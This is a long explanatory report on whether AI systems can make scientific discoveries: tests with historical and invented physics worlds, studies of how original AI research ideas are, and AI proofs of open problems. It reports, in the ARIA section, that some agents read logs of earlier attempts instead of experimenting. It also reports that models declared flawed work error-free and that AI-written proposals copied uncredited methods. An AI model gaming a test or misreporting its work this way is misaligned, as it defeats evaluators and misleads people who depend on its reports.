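So the model that failed to invent quantum mechanics was also guessing on the harder school questions. The comparison is slightly unfair, because some questions use words or facts from after 1900. When Levine and colleagues removed anachronistic questions from their own tests, the knowledge gap between Talkie and a modern twin shrank by about half. But a small modern model does so much better that anachronism probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

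Some of the weakness comes from the texts. Those from before 1931 have to be scanned from paper, and the software that converts the scans into text makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computing, models trained on raw scanned text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple clean-up raised this to 70%. The texts also contain little physics. A dedicated collection of scientific papers makes up 0.13% of Luo and colleagues' training text, although many of the books are about science too. The collections are also mostly or entirely in English, while Einstein and Planck published in German.

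Talkie's reinforcement learning also differed from that of current models. It taught Talkie to hold a conversation, whereas developers train current models on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers. Builders of historical models could do something similar with the many exercises in nineteenth-century textbooks and university examinations. Levine and colleagues also expect much larger models. In April 2026 they were training one at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and estimated that more than a trillion tokens of historical text exist, enough for something like the original ChatGPT. That would still be far behind the systems people use for research now.

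Nearly every human failed this test too. Roughly a thousand academic physicists were working in 1907, and one of them proposed the equivalence principle. A model as good as a typical physicist of the time would fail almost every run, so testers would need many runs, or many different discoveries, to show that machines do worse than people.

### Why a success would be hard to read

If a model produced the equivalence principle and nobody could find later text in its training data, the next thing to check would be the prompt. Someone who knows the answer will naturally mention falling bodies and the speed of light, and leave out what turned out not to matter. In 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann published measurements of fast electrons that seemed to contradict special relativity, and many astronomers were still trying to explain Mercury's orbit with unseen matter. A fair test would include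 such material without indicating which of it is reliable. It would probably also give the model a searchable library, because a model trained to predict the next token across hundreds of billions of tokens would retain little from a few recent papers.

Hindsight can also enter when people read the answers. If a model writes 10,000 speculations about gravity and a physicist picks out the one that resembles Einstein's, the physicist has done the evaluation. This is Zhang's "pulses" problem on a larger scale. The test should require the model to choose its best proposal before anyone looks, and to derive what would follow if it were true. For the equivalence principle, it should derive at least the bending of light and the slowing of clocks. The MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, whom Zhang cites, thinks people should judge such systems by the simplicity and scope of their theories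 as well as by accurate predictions. Simplicity and scope matter here because in 1907 the new principle predicted almost nothing that anyone could yet measure.

### What would count for or against the body

A clean success by a text-only model would show that a thinker doesn't need bodily experience, either while learning or while having such an idea. One convincing case would be enough, because Zahavy says these models can't make the jump at all. The success wouldn't rule out that somebody once needed a body, since people with bodies wrote every text in the collection. If the model had learned by trial and error on physics problems, or had asked the testers for experiments as the formal test allows, its success would be compatible with Sutton's view that discovery takes interactive experience.

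A model's failure to propose the equivalence principle would suggest that it needed a body only if the model were otherwise good at the physics of 1906. It should be able to work out the principle's consequences when given the principle, and to rediscover results from the next few years that don't seem to involve bodily intuition, such as Einstein's 1907 explanation of why very cold solids take so little heat to warm up, which applied Planck's portions of energy to vibrating atoms. If it did all this and still never proposed the equivalence principle, Zahavy's explanation would become more plausible. It would become much more plausible if a second model with the same texts and the same amount of training, plus time in a simulated world of falling and accelerating objects, did propose the principle. If neither model did, they would more likely be missing something else, such as the judgment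 to see that an old coincidence was worth explaining.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also considers whether AI systems might rediscover old theories, or find simple laws in artificial worlds, and still produce nothing comparable about the real world. This might be partly because the undiscovered theories of physics may be too complicated or too hard to test. In that case, people would also be unable to make such discoveries, even though they have bodies.

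## Can AI agents work out the laws of an invented world?

Models trained only on old texts are weak, and later knowledge can leak into their training data. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a world with its own laws of physics and simulating it. Nobody has written about that world, so even the strongest current model can't recall how it works. The model can also run experiments there, which gives it interactive experience without a body.

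*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, May 2026), the most detailed test of this kind, uses 22 small worlds of moving particles. In one, gravity weakens unusually quickly with distance, and in another, a constant drift pushes everything north. An earlier test, NewtonBench (2025), altered textbook laws in 324 tasks across 12 areas of physics. Wiemann and colleagues report that leading models solved about 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and only half as many when the measurements contained a little noise. They object that tests like NewtonBench largely reveal which quantities matter, and that finding this out is often the hard part of a real breakthrough.

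### How DiscoverPhysics works

An agent gets up to 16 rounds in each world. In each round it decides where to put some test particles, how fast they start moving and when to measure them, and the simulator returns slightly noisy measurements. The agent can also propose a formula and ask a program to fit its constants to the data so far. At the end it submits a short written explanation and code that predicts how particles will move.

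To pass, the agent's code must predict the paths of new particles with a mean squared error below 10% of the variance in those paths, and its explanation must score at least 9 out of 10. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation against a marking guide that experts wrote for that world.

Wiemann and colleagues gave eleven models five attempts at each of the 22 worlds. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed half of the worlds at least once, and GPT-5.5 passed 36%. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, and one open-weight model each passed only one world, and four models passed none. On a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed only 26% of the time. This lower figure is probably closer to what a scientist would get from such an agent in an unfamiliar field, where nobody has a marking guide to show which of five explanations is the good one.

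### One world, two attempts

In one of the worlds, a fixed source alternately attracts and repels a nearby particle. The particle's outward acceleration at distance $r$ and time $t$ is roughly

$$a = -\,0.8\,\frac{p_1}{p_2}\,\frac{\cos(\pi t/2)}{r}$$

where $p_1$ is the strength of the source and $p_2$ is the particle's inertia. The force completes a cycle every four units of time. An agent that assumes the laws of nature stay the same from one moment to the next will therefore go wrong.

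In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a broad sweep of positions and times and noticed that the particles' velocities oscillated. In the second round, it measured over much longer periods. It concluded in the third that the force itself must depend on time, checked this with a fit, and submitted the right law in the fourth.

The same model failed in another attempt that differed only in its random seed. It began with a similar sweep but looked at the early measurements, which fitted a steady attraction proportional to $1/r$. It then chose even shorter experiments to confirm this. At $t = 0.2$ the cosine is still 0.95, so the true law and the wrong one give nearly the same results over such short times. Its one attempt at a fit failed with an error. By the fifth round the agent was confident, because it had measured only at these short times.

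So the model could drop the assumption of constant laws, but whether it did so depended on which experiments it happened to choose.

### Choosing the experiments

Wiemann and colleagues tested how much this choice matters by having a program place the particles at random, while the agent still saw the results and proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did worse with random experiments than with their own. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 when there were few rounds, but its explanations hardly improved after four rounds, while Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving as it got more. The open-weight models did about as well with random experiments as with their own, which suggests that they weren't learning much from being able to choose.

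*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, October 2026) seems to show the opposite. It gave models either a preset batch of measurements or the option to request their own, one step at a time. With eight preset measurements, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found an accurate formula for 65% of a set of altered laws. When it chose its own experiments, it had solved only 31% after eight steps. But this comparison counts an agent as failing if it was still experimenting after eight steps, and the preset measurements were designed rather than random. With no fixed limit on experiments, GPT-6 Astra recovered the exact law more often than it did from four preset measurements, though some weaker models did worse. Choosing experiments seems to help mainly models that are already good at interpreting the results.

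This fits Sutton's view that discovery requires trying things and observing the results. It also shows that access to a world isn't enough, since the weaker models had the same access and gained little from it.

### Things the agents couldn't see

The strongest models did worst when a world contained something hidden. In one world, 30 background particles look alike but belong to three kinds, one of which repels the test particles while the others attract them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed all ten of their attempts there, each time submitting a law in which every particle pulled equally. In two attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out from the data that the particles differed, but then dismissed the finding as overfitting.

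In another world, ten invisible particles pull on the test particles, but neither model ever proposed that they existed. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times larger than the visible particles could explain, and attributed the difference to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 invented a smooth force pulling everything towards the centre.

These failures show that both models readily explain away results that don't fit, a weakness that would matter for discovery. They aren't evidence that models can't form new concepts, because invisible matter is a familiar one. Both models were certainly trained on text about dark matter and the supposed planet Vulcan, but they failed to apply the idea to an unfamiliar case.

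Other failures came mostly from code rather than ideas. On a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, four of GPT-5.5's five attempts found the correct form of the law but failed because their code mishandled a particle passing straight through the source. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes described the right physics in words and then wrote code that didn't match. Claude Opus 4.7 itself produced these counts by analyzing the transcripts, so they are only a rough guide.

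### Predicting without explaining

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the eleven models, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave slightly better explanations. The difference between predicting and explaining matters because a formula can fit the data without containing the concept that explains them. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton's theory made much the same predictions for planets, but it also explained the motion of cannonballs and the tides.

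Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for this difference in a neural network. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict orbits accurately even in solar systems it had never seen. Then they trained it further on a small number of examples of the force acting on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

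$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted the forces badly, although a few examples should have been enough if it had already learned something like this law. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. The network had learned a collection of shortcuts that worked for orbits.

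This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require the underlying concept. It is weaker evidence about current AI agents, because the network had learned only to continue sequences of positions, couldn't run experiments, and had never read any physics. Keyon Vafa made a similar distinction in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), saying that the study tested whether models had made the leap from predictions to understanding, not whether they could. A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), reports that a transformer did learn the Newtonian picture once researchers built some simple, general assumptions into it. The failure therefore isn't inherent to this kind of network, though people supplied the assumptions that corrected it.

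Explanations are also harder to judge than predictions. In one DiscoverPhysics world, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 predicted new paths almost perfectly with an inverse-square force, but its explanation scored only 5 out of 10. The judge said it had missed the unusual equation behind the force, which uses a fractional power of the Laplacian, the operator physicists use to describe how a source's influence spreads through space. But in two dimensions, the square root of the Laplacian gives exactly an inverse-square force with a strength of $1/(2\pi) \approx 0.16$, and Qwen3.5 had fitted 0.17. If the designers used the square root, the model had found the right force and lost marks for leaving out the equation behind it. Physicists might reasonably disagree about whether that omission is a failure of understanding.

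### Beyond moving particles

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tested agents on other sciences. Its *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (June 2026) describes Albert, a system that works in five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden rules that don't hold on Earth. A language model, playing several roles in turn, explores, proposes hypotheses, picks one to test and runs the experiment with simulated instruments. It repeats this for up to 24 hours.

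ARIA gave each model three runs per world and kept the best:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one rule | All rules |
| Chemistry | All five rules | Two rules |
| Ecology, genetics and physics | At most three of five in each | At most three of five in each |

The last three worlds contain some rules that no model found. Even so, overall scores rose considerably in the six months before June 2026. The scoring is generous because it counts the rules a model finds but subtracts nothing for the false ones it proposes. ARIA keeps the details of the worlds secret so they don't end up in training data. It also had to isolate the runs from each other, because some agents in early tests tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

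### The pull of familiar physics

Invented worlds can also show how much a model's reading holds it back. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (July 2026), Dong Zhang gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro short descriptions, in everyday language, of events in three invented worlds. The models couldn't run experiments. They had to infer the rules, restate them precisely and predict what would happen in new situations. Each model made five attempts at each world.

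In the first world, force produces speed instead of acceleration, so $F = mv$ replaces Newton's $F = ma$. A block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops when the pulling stops. The models passed 6 of 15 attempts, or 9 of 15 on physics alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to $F = ma$ in four of its five attempts, even though the descriptions contradicted it. GPT-5.5 got the physics right all five times but failed three attempts because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised.

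The second world follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster and a cart stops when nobody pushes it. The models again passed 6 of 15. Some of the marking was harsh. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would not use the standard answer about falling feathers, and it lost marks because mentioning that answer counted as using it.

In the third world, everything an observer can measure shrinks by 1% per second, whether it is the swing of a spring, the heat of a cup, the spin of a top or the size of an orbit. The models passed 0 of 15. They always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions had the wrong size, mostly because they assumed that energy was what decayed. A spring shows why this goes wrong. If its swing starts at 10 cm and shrinks by 1% per second, after 100 seconds it is

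$$10 \times 0.99^{100} \approx 3.7\ \text{cm}$$

In ordinary physics a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so taking 1% per second from the energy gives a swing of about 6 cm. Four of the eight attempts that failed at the first stage failed because the model didn't infer that one rate governed all four kinds of change. Making that inference is a small version of the step Einstein took when he treated two separate phenomena as one.

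The models were also poor at catching their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 attempts with an error in the physics, the model reviewed its work and reported no errors.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pull toward real laws in SciGame, which pairs them with altered versions. From four preset measurements, nine models recovered the exact form of classical laws 59% of the time on average, but never recovered the altered versions. Memory explains part of that gap, but the altered laws may also be harder. SciGame includes laws from papers published between April and September 2026, after the models' reported training cutoffs, and the models did better on the real versions of these (21%) than on the altered ones (9%). They can't have memorised these laws, though general expectations about what a law looks like may have helped.

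These errors fit poorly with the view that machines fail because they lack a body. Aristotle's mechanics is much closer than Newton's to what people feel when they push a cart. The models that failed under Aristotle's mechanics mostly went back to textbook physics, so they had more trouble setting aside what they had read than imagining what a body would feel.

### When nobody says what to look for

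In DiscoverPhysics, agents are told that the laws may differ from ours, a hint Einstein did not have. Yang, Wang and colleagues gave no such hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026). They put twelve models in a simulated room of balls and boxes with the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn." Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered law. The models could push and throw things and design instruments such as pendulums and scales.

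GPT-6 Astra discovered the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, while the other eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, never did. In one room, a hidden force drives a red ball north, and any push pauses that force for a while. GPT-6 Astra saw the ball start moving again by itself, postponed its planned test and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and carried on with its plan.

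When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra that laws might be altered and gave it a clue, its rate rose to 28.6%. When the model couldn't build instruments, the rate fell to 4.8%. Raising the limit from 100 to 500 turns didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40.

The scores of zero understate how well the other models did. Claude Opus 5 identified the right law as often as GPT-6 Astra made full discoveries, but none of its reports met the requirement that the experiments support every claim. The instruction also didn't ask for a law, so a model that only described the room had arguably followed it. Still, the results support a weaker form of Runco's claim that AI doesn't find problems nobody has given it. Most of these models rarely turned an odd observation into a question they could answer, though one sometimes did.

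### What the designers supplied

All these worlds came from someone who already knew the answer, or from a program following that person's instructions. Many of the laws in DiscoverPhysics use existing physics, such as the screened forces that physicists first proposed for atomic nuclei. Wiemann and colleagues say their worlds are unusual rather than genuinely novel. An agent that solves one has found something it didn't know about that world, but it has added no concept to physics. Often it has recognised that a concept from one part of physics fits unfamiliar measurements.

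The designers also usually decided what could be measured. The agents received positions, velocities and adjustable properties such as $p_1$ and $p_2$, so they didn't have to work out that inertia was worth separating from the strength of a source. In the hidden-particle worlds, the agents had to do more of this work themselves, and they did badly.

The successes show that a model without a body can, based on experiments it chose itself, drop an assumption as basic as the constancy of physical laws. This counts against any general claim that language models can only repeat the frameworks they have read. The low scores are harder to interpret because the tests compare models only with each other, and a physicist with 16 rounds of noisy data might also miss ten invisible particles.

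A harder test would use a world whose simplest description its designers don't know. Nobody could write a marking guide in advance, so graders would have to judge a new theory by whether it correctly predicts things that the old one got wrong.

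## How original are the research ideas that language models propose?

A new research idea can't be checked against a known answer, so most studies of AI-generated ideas rely on experts' ratings. In the first large comparison of this kind, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. That result is less impressive in light of later work, which found that the ratings were a poor guide to whether an idea would work or whether somebody had already had it.

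### Ratings before and after the experiments

Si and colleagues asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to write one idea each. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. All the ideas were about better ways to prompt, or instruct, a language model, because such projects are cheap to carry out. A model then rewrote every idea in the same style, and 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

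The human writers didn't submit their best ideas. Most came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed on which ideas were strong and which were weak only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested how well the ideas worked. They randomly assigned 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing whose idea each was based on.

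| Score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas fell significantly more than the human ideas on all four scores and lost their lead. They ended up below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

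Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see when it barely beat a simple alternative or when an obvious comparison was missing. The people running the experiments changed some details. In six AI projects, for example, they replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

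The drop in novelty scores is odd because nobody changed the core methods. Other researchers could have published similar ideas in the meantime, but that should have lowered the scores for human ideas too. Perhaps the first reviewers rated ideas as novel when they only sounded promising, or missed earlier work that was easier to spot from a full paper.

### Uncredited copying

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead told reviewers to assume that a document was copied and look for the source. Thirteen experts checked 50 AI-written documents. Most were newly generated proposals from Si and colleagues' program, and ten were papers by the AI Scientist, a system that writes entire research papers.

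The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) proposed a method that matched one in existing papers or borrowed heavily from two or three of them without credit, and the source papers' authors agreed. The figure was 36% including cases where those authors couldn't be reached. The experts rated only two documents as completely original. The program's own check for such overlap removes only about 1% of its proposals. Two of the four proposals that Si and colleagues published as examples were among the confirmed cases.

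Gupta and Pruthi didn't check human proposals in the same way, so we can't tell from their figures whether models copy more than people do. Some of the overlaps may also be independent reinvention, which would make the ideas new to the model even though someone else had them first. But the study shows that an idea can look original to an expert who isn't searching for its source.

### When a different solution is only different

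In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on problems that researchers had already solved. They had a model read the abstracts of 1,214 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and describe each paper's problem without its solution. Other models then proposed solutions and revised them in response to criticism, without searching the literature. The best model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, solved over 70% of the problems but reached the published solution in at most 19% of cases.

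In a separate blind test on newer problems, 20 researchers compared AI solutions with published ones. Excluding ties, they preferred the AI solution 73.5% of the time for solving the problem and 65.2% for originality. But nobody implemented the AI solutions. "Solved" means another language model judged the proposal feasible and complete. The drop in scores after Si and colleagues' experiments is a good reason to distrust such judgments.

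Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than recalling answers. The low rate of rediscovery supports their conclusion, but it isn't evidence of transformational novelty. Mathematicians have found hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem, for example, and a new proof usually doesn't change the rules of geometry.

Some of the AI solutions were more conventional than the published ones. One problem was to make a type of neural network better at estimating its own uncertainty. The published paper borrowed from models of how biological neurons fire, while both language models tested proposed standard methods from probability theory. Another was to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. The published solution came from processor design, where a chip starts on the likely next step before it is clear whether that step will be needed. The language models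 suggested storing earlier results and compiling the code.

The set-up also makes transformation hard to detect, because people supply the problem and the judge assesses whether the answer solves it. Saccheri, for example, was trying to prove the parallel postulate, and Lobachevsky's geometry would have failed as a solution to that problem.

### The kinds of ideas that models prefer

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas from nine newer models with those in 11,683 published papers. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it, then gave the models the titles and abstracts of those works and asked for a new idea. Another model sorted all the ideas by motivation and method.

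A need to connect separate lines of work motivated 12.1% of the human ideas and 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5.1% of the human ideas and 22% to 39% of the models' ideas. People proposed replacing part of an existing approach in 9.1% of their ideas, compared with 0.9% for the two models examined more closely.

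In Boden's terms, the models leaned heavily towards combinational novelty. Replacing a part is closer to dropping an assumption, although most of the human replacements were probably routine too. The prompt may have contributed to the difference, since it told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which could encourage ideas that connect them. But Chen and colleagues report that other prompts led to the same preference. The human ideas had also passed peer review, while the models each had one attempt.

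### Do different models have the same ideas?

In the 2024 study, Si and colleagues' program wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. Asking several models might seem to solve this. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave recent papers to 12 models and asked for hypotheses that would extend the work. They measured variety with the Vendi score,

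$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between the ideas, divided by the number of ideas. Ten identical ideas score 1, and ten ideas with nothing in common score 10. For papers on materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model scored 2.9, and ten from ten different models scored only 3.6.

A score of 3.6 doesn't necessarily mean that only three or four of the ten ideas were distinct. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) reports that even genuinely different answers to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, partly because they share a topic and a style. Ten ideas that all had a similarity of 0.70 to each other would have a Vendi score of about 3.2, so ten different ideas could score 3.6. The low score is therefore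 weak evidence that the hypotheses were alike, though a result about metaphors can't show that they were different.

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had 26 models propose hypotheses about puzzles taken from recent papers, mostly in biology and medicine. Hypotheses from models that reason at length before answering were as varied as those from the papers' authors, while hypotheses from the other models were more alike. Chen and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made two models even more likely to propose connecting things. Both findings can be true, because Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, and a model that always proposes connecting two topics can still produce varied hypotheses by choosing different topics.

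Human authors rarely proposed that an expected effect doesn't exist (0.8% of papers), and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors proposed this, none of the models did. This could matter for transformation, because dropping an assumption sometimes means proposing that something doesn't exist. Einstein's special relativity, for example, didn't need the ether that was supposed to carry light. But the authors may have had early results that the models didn't have.

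### Do AI-written papers introduce new concepts?

Complete papers might show more than proposals do. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that one paper by the AI Scientist scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop, where standards are lower than at the main conference. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes a later system that started from accepted papers by people. Two automated reviewers scored its papers higher than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. Both results concern the quality of the papers, and a very good paper may not change any of the concepts in its field.

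*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) comes closer to measuring new concepts. It scores the novelty of AI-written papers by how rare their keywords are in the collection. A paper that coined a useful term would score highly at first, but its score would fall as later papers adopted the term, even though someone looking for transformation would want to find such successful concepts.

None of these studies checked whether other researchers had adopted a concept from an AI-written paper.

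### What a novelty score can detect

*Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) includes a typical scale for rating novelty. The scale describes one kind of idea as absent from existing work and says it "potentially encourages new thinking or opens up new research directions". To apply this description, a rater has to predict how the idea might affect later research. The rater can check that the idea is absent from existing work by searching the literature, though Gupta and Pruthi's results show how easy it is to miss something.

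Such predictions are least reliable for transformational ideas, because raters have to judge them from within the old framework. When an idea first appears, no one can yet observe whether others will build on it. Franceschelli and Musolesi call testing for transformational creativity an open and possibly unsolvable problem, and think such creativity will probably become visible only once an agent has, for example, invented a new way of programming.

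Automated raters add problems of their own:

- Bao and colleagues found that AI judges rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. One model gave them 6.67 on average, against 4.36 for the authors'.
- Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, call a similar result for research questions a "novelty mirage", because human experts disagreed with the high ratings.
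- In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human experts rated AI and human research plans about equally, while all four AI reviewers gave the AI plans roughly one point more.
- According to *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026), small changes to a judge's prompt can produce large changes in its accuracy.

### Waiting to see what happens

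The alternative is to compare AI ideas with later papers, as *HindSight* (2026) does using papers that came out after the model's knowledge ends. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, used the same approach to test programs that check ideas for novelty. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 3,000 proposals based on 30 recent papers. In 407 of these (14%), another model found at least one contribution that was missing from the earlier papers it checked but present in papers published later. Among existing programs, those that caught the most copies also tended to reject more of these 407 proposals.

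So models sometimes anticipate what researchers later publish. But the later papers all cited the paper that the proposal started from, and they appeared within months. This test, like the test of ShadowMiner's hypotheses, would therefore miss an idea that was years ahead of its field.

Citations, replication and later use are other delayed measures. Citations show that people noticed an idea, though they may cite it only to criticise it. Replication shows that a result holds up, but routine results can replicate too. Later use is closest to what the test for transformation requires, especially if someone counts how many later results depend on the new concept. But it also depends on what scientists want to work on. The scientists in Bao and colleagues' study were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those hypotheses as less novel. They also knew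 that the hypotheses came from AI. A good AI idea could fail this test because nobody wanted to work on it, or because it sat unread in a dataset.

### Did any study test experience?

No ideation study has given a model a body or feelings to see whether its ideas improved. The humans in the comparison group had professional experience, which may explain why their ideas held up better when people tried them. Someone who has run many failed experiments may promise less and choose methods more likely to work. Bisht and colleagues point out that published papers leave out most failures, so models can't learn much about them by reading. But the human and AI ideas differed in many other ways, so this explanation remains a guess.

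Interactive experience is easier to vary. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas into code, runs the experiments and shows the model the results before it proposes more. One task was to find a better way to train a small model to solve maths problems. The starting method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best AI idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment. On a second task, the system cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took about two minutes.

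The most relevant comparison was on the second task, where GPT-5 proposed up to 240 ideas with or without seeing earlier results. Its ideas were clearly better when it saw the results. This is evidence that trying things helps, but it isn't a clean test, because the model also saw its earlier ideas. A third condition, in which the model saw those ideas without the results, would separate the two effects. The researchers also scored how well the ideas worked, not how original they were. The best idea on the maths task was to remove two standard components from the training method and tune what was left, which is useful but not really a new concept.

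More experience didn't always help. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. When Si and colleagues used the experimental results to train a model by reinforcement learning, its ideas improved on average but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a form of training that runs fewer experiments, because a second model predicts the results of most of them. This allows far more practice, but a surprising idea earns a reward only if the second model predicts that it will work.

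## Did the AI proofs of 2026 bring new mathematical concepts?

Mathematics avoids most of the trouble with rating research ideas, because a proof checker can verify a result regardless of anyone's opinion. In 2026, AI systems settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including the Riemann hypothesis. None of these systems had a body, and nobody has shown that any of them felt anything. These results show that a thinker can solve the deepest open problems in mathematics without having a body, either while learning or while working on the problem. Somebody may still have needed a body in the past, because the systems learned from human mathematics, which Lakoff and Núñez trace to bodily activity.

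Whether the proofs contain new concepts is harder to settle. A mathematician can solve a famous problem by cleverly combining known tools or by founding a new theory, and a proof checker will accept either proof if it is correct. Someone has to read the proof to find out which kind it is, and that reading has barely begun for the most important of these results.

### Pairs of points at equal distances

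In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance, which makes about $2n$ pairs. Shrinking the grid until five steps make one unit does better. Each point then has 12 neighbours at distance one, four of them straight ahead and eight at an angle, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. That makes about $6n$ pairs. Erdős showed that better-chosen distances make the number of pairs grow slightly faster than the number of points, and conjectured that no arrangement does much better:

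$$u(n) \le n^{1+o(1)}$$

Here $u(n)$ is the largest possible number of pairs, and $o(1)$ stands for a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. Erdős's grid works because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in many ways. The model replaced the whole numbers with number systems from algebraic number theory that offer more ways to produce the same distance.

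Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, pointed out that the model used some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by people. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, he nevertheless thinks no human should get credit for the solution itself. Sendhil Mullainathan thinks the result brought small new abstractions built from known ideas. That would make it mostly combinational, though work built from known ideas can be more than that. Lobachevsky, for example, built his geometry from familiar points and lines. It would matter more if mathematicians started using the model's abstractions on other problems, but Sawin's improvement concerns the same problem.

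### An assumption that many results relied on

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has $n$ yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions. Each condition lists a value for each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its listed value. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes $2^n$ attempts. Faster methods exist, but Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi hypothesised in the late 1990s that every method needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed $\delta > 0$.

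In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released an algorithm that refutes the exponential time hypothesis by solving 3-SAT in $2^{o(n)}$ steps. For example, an algorithm that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would have an exponent of 100 for 10,000 variables, where the hypothesis required at least some fixed fraction of 10,000. Such an algorithm would still be far too slow to show that P equals NP, so that question remains open. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

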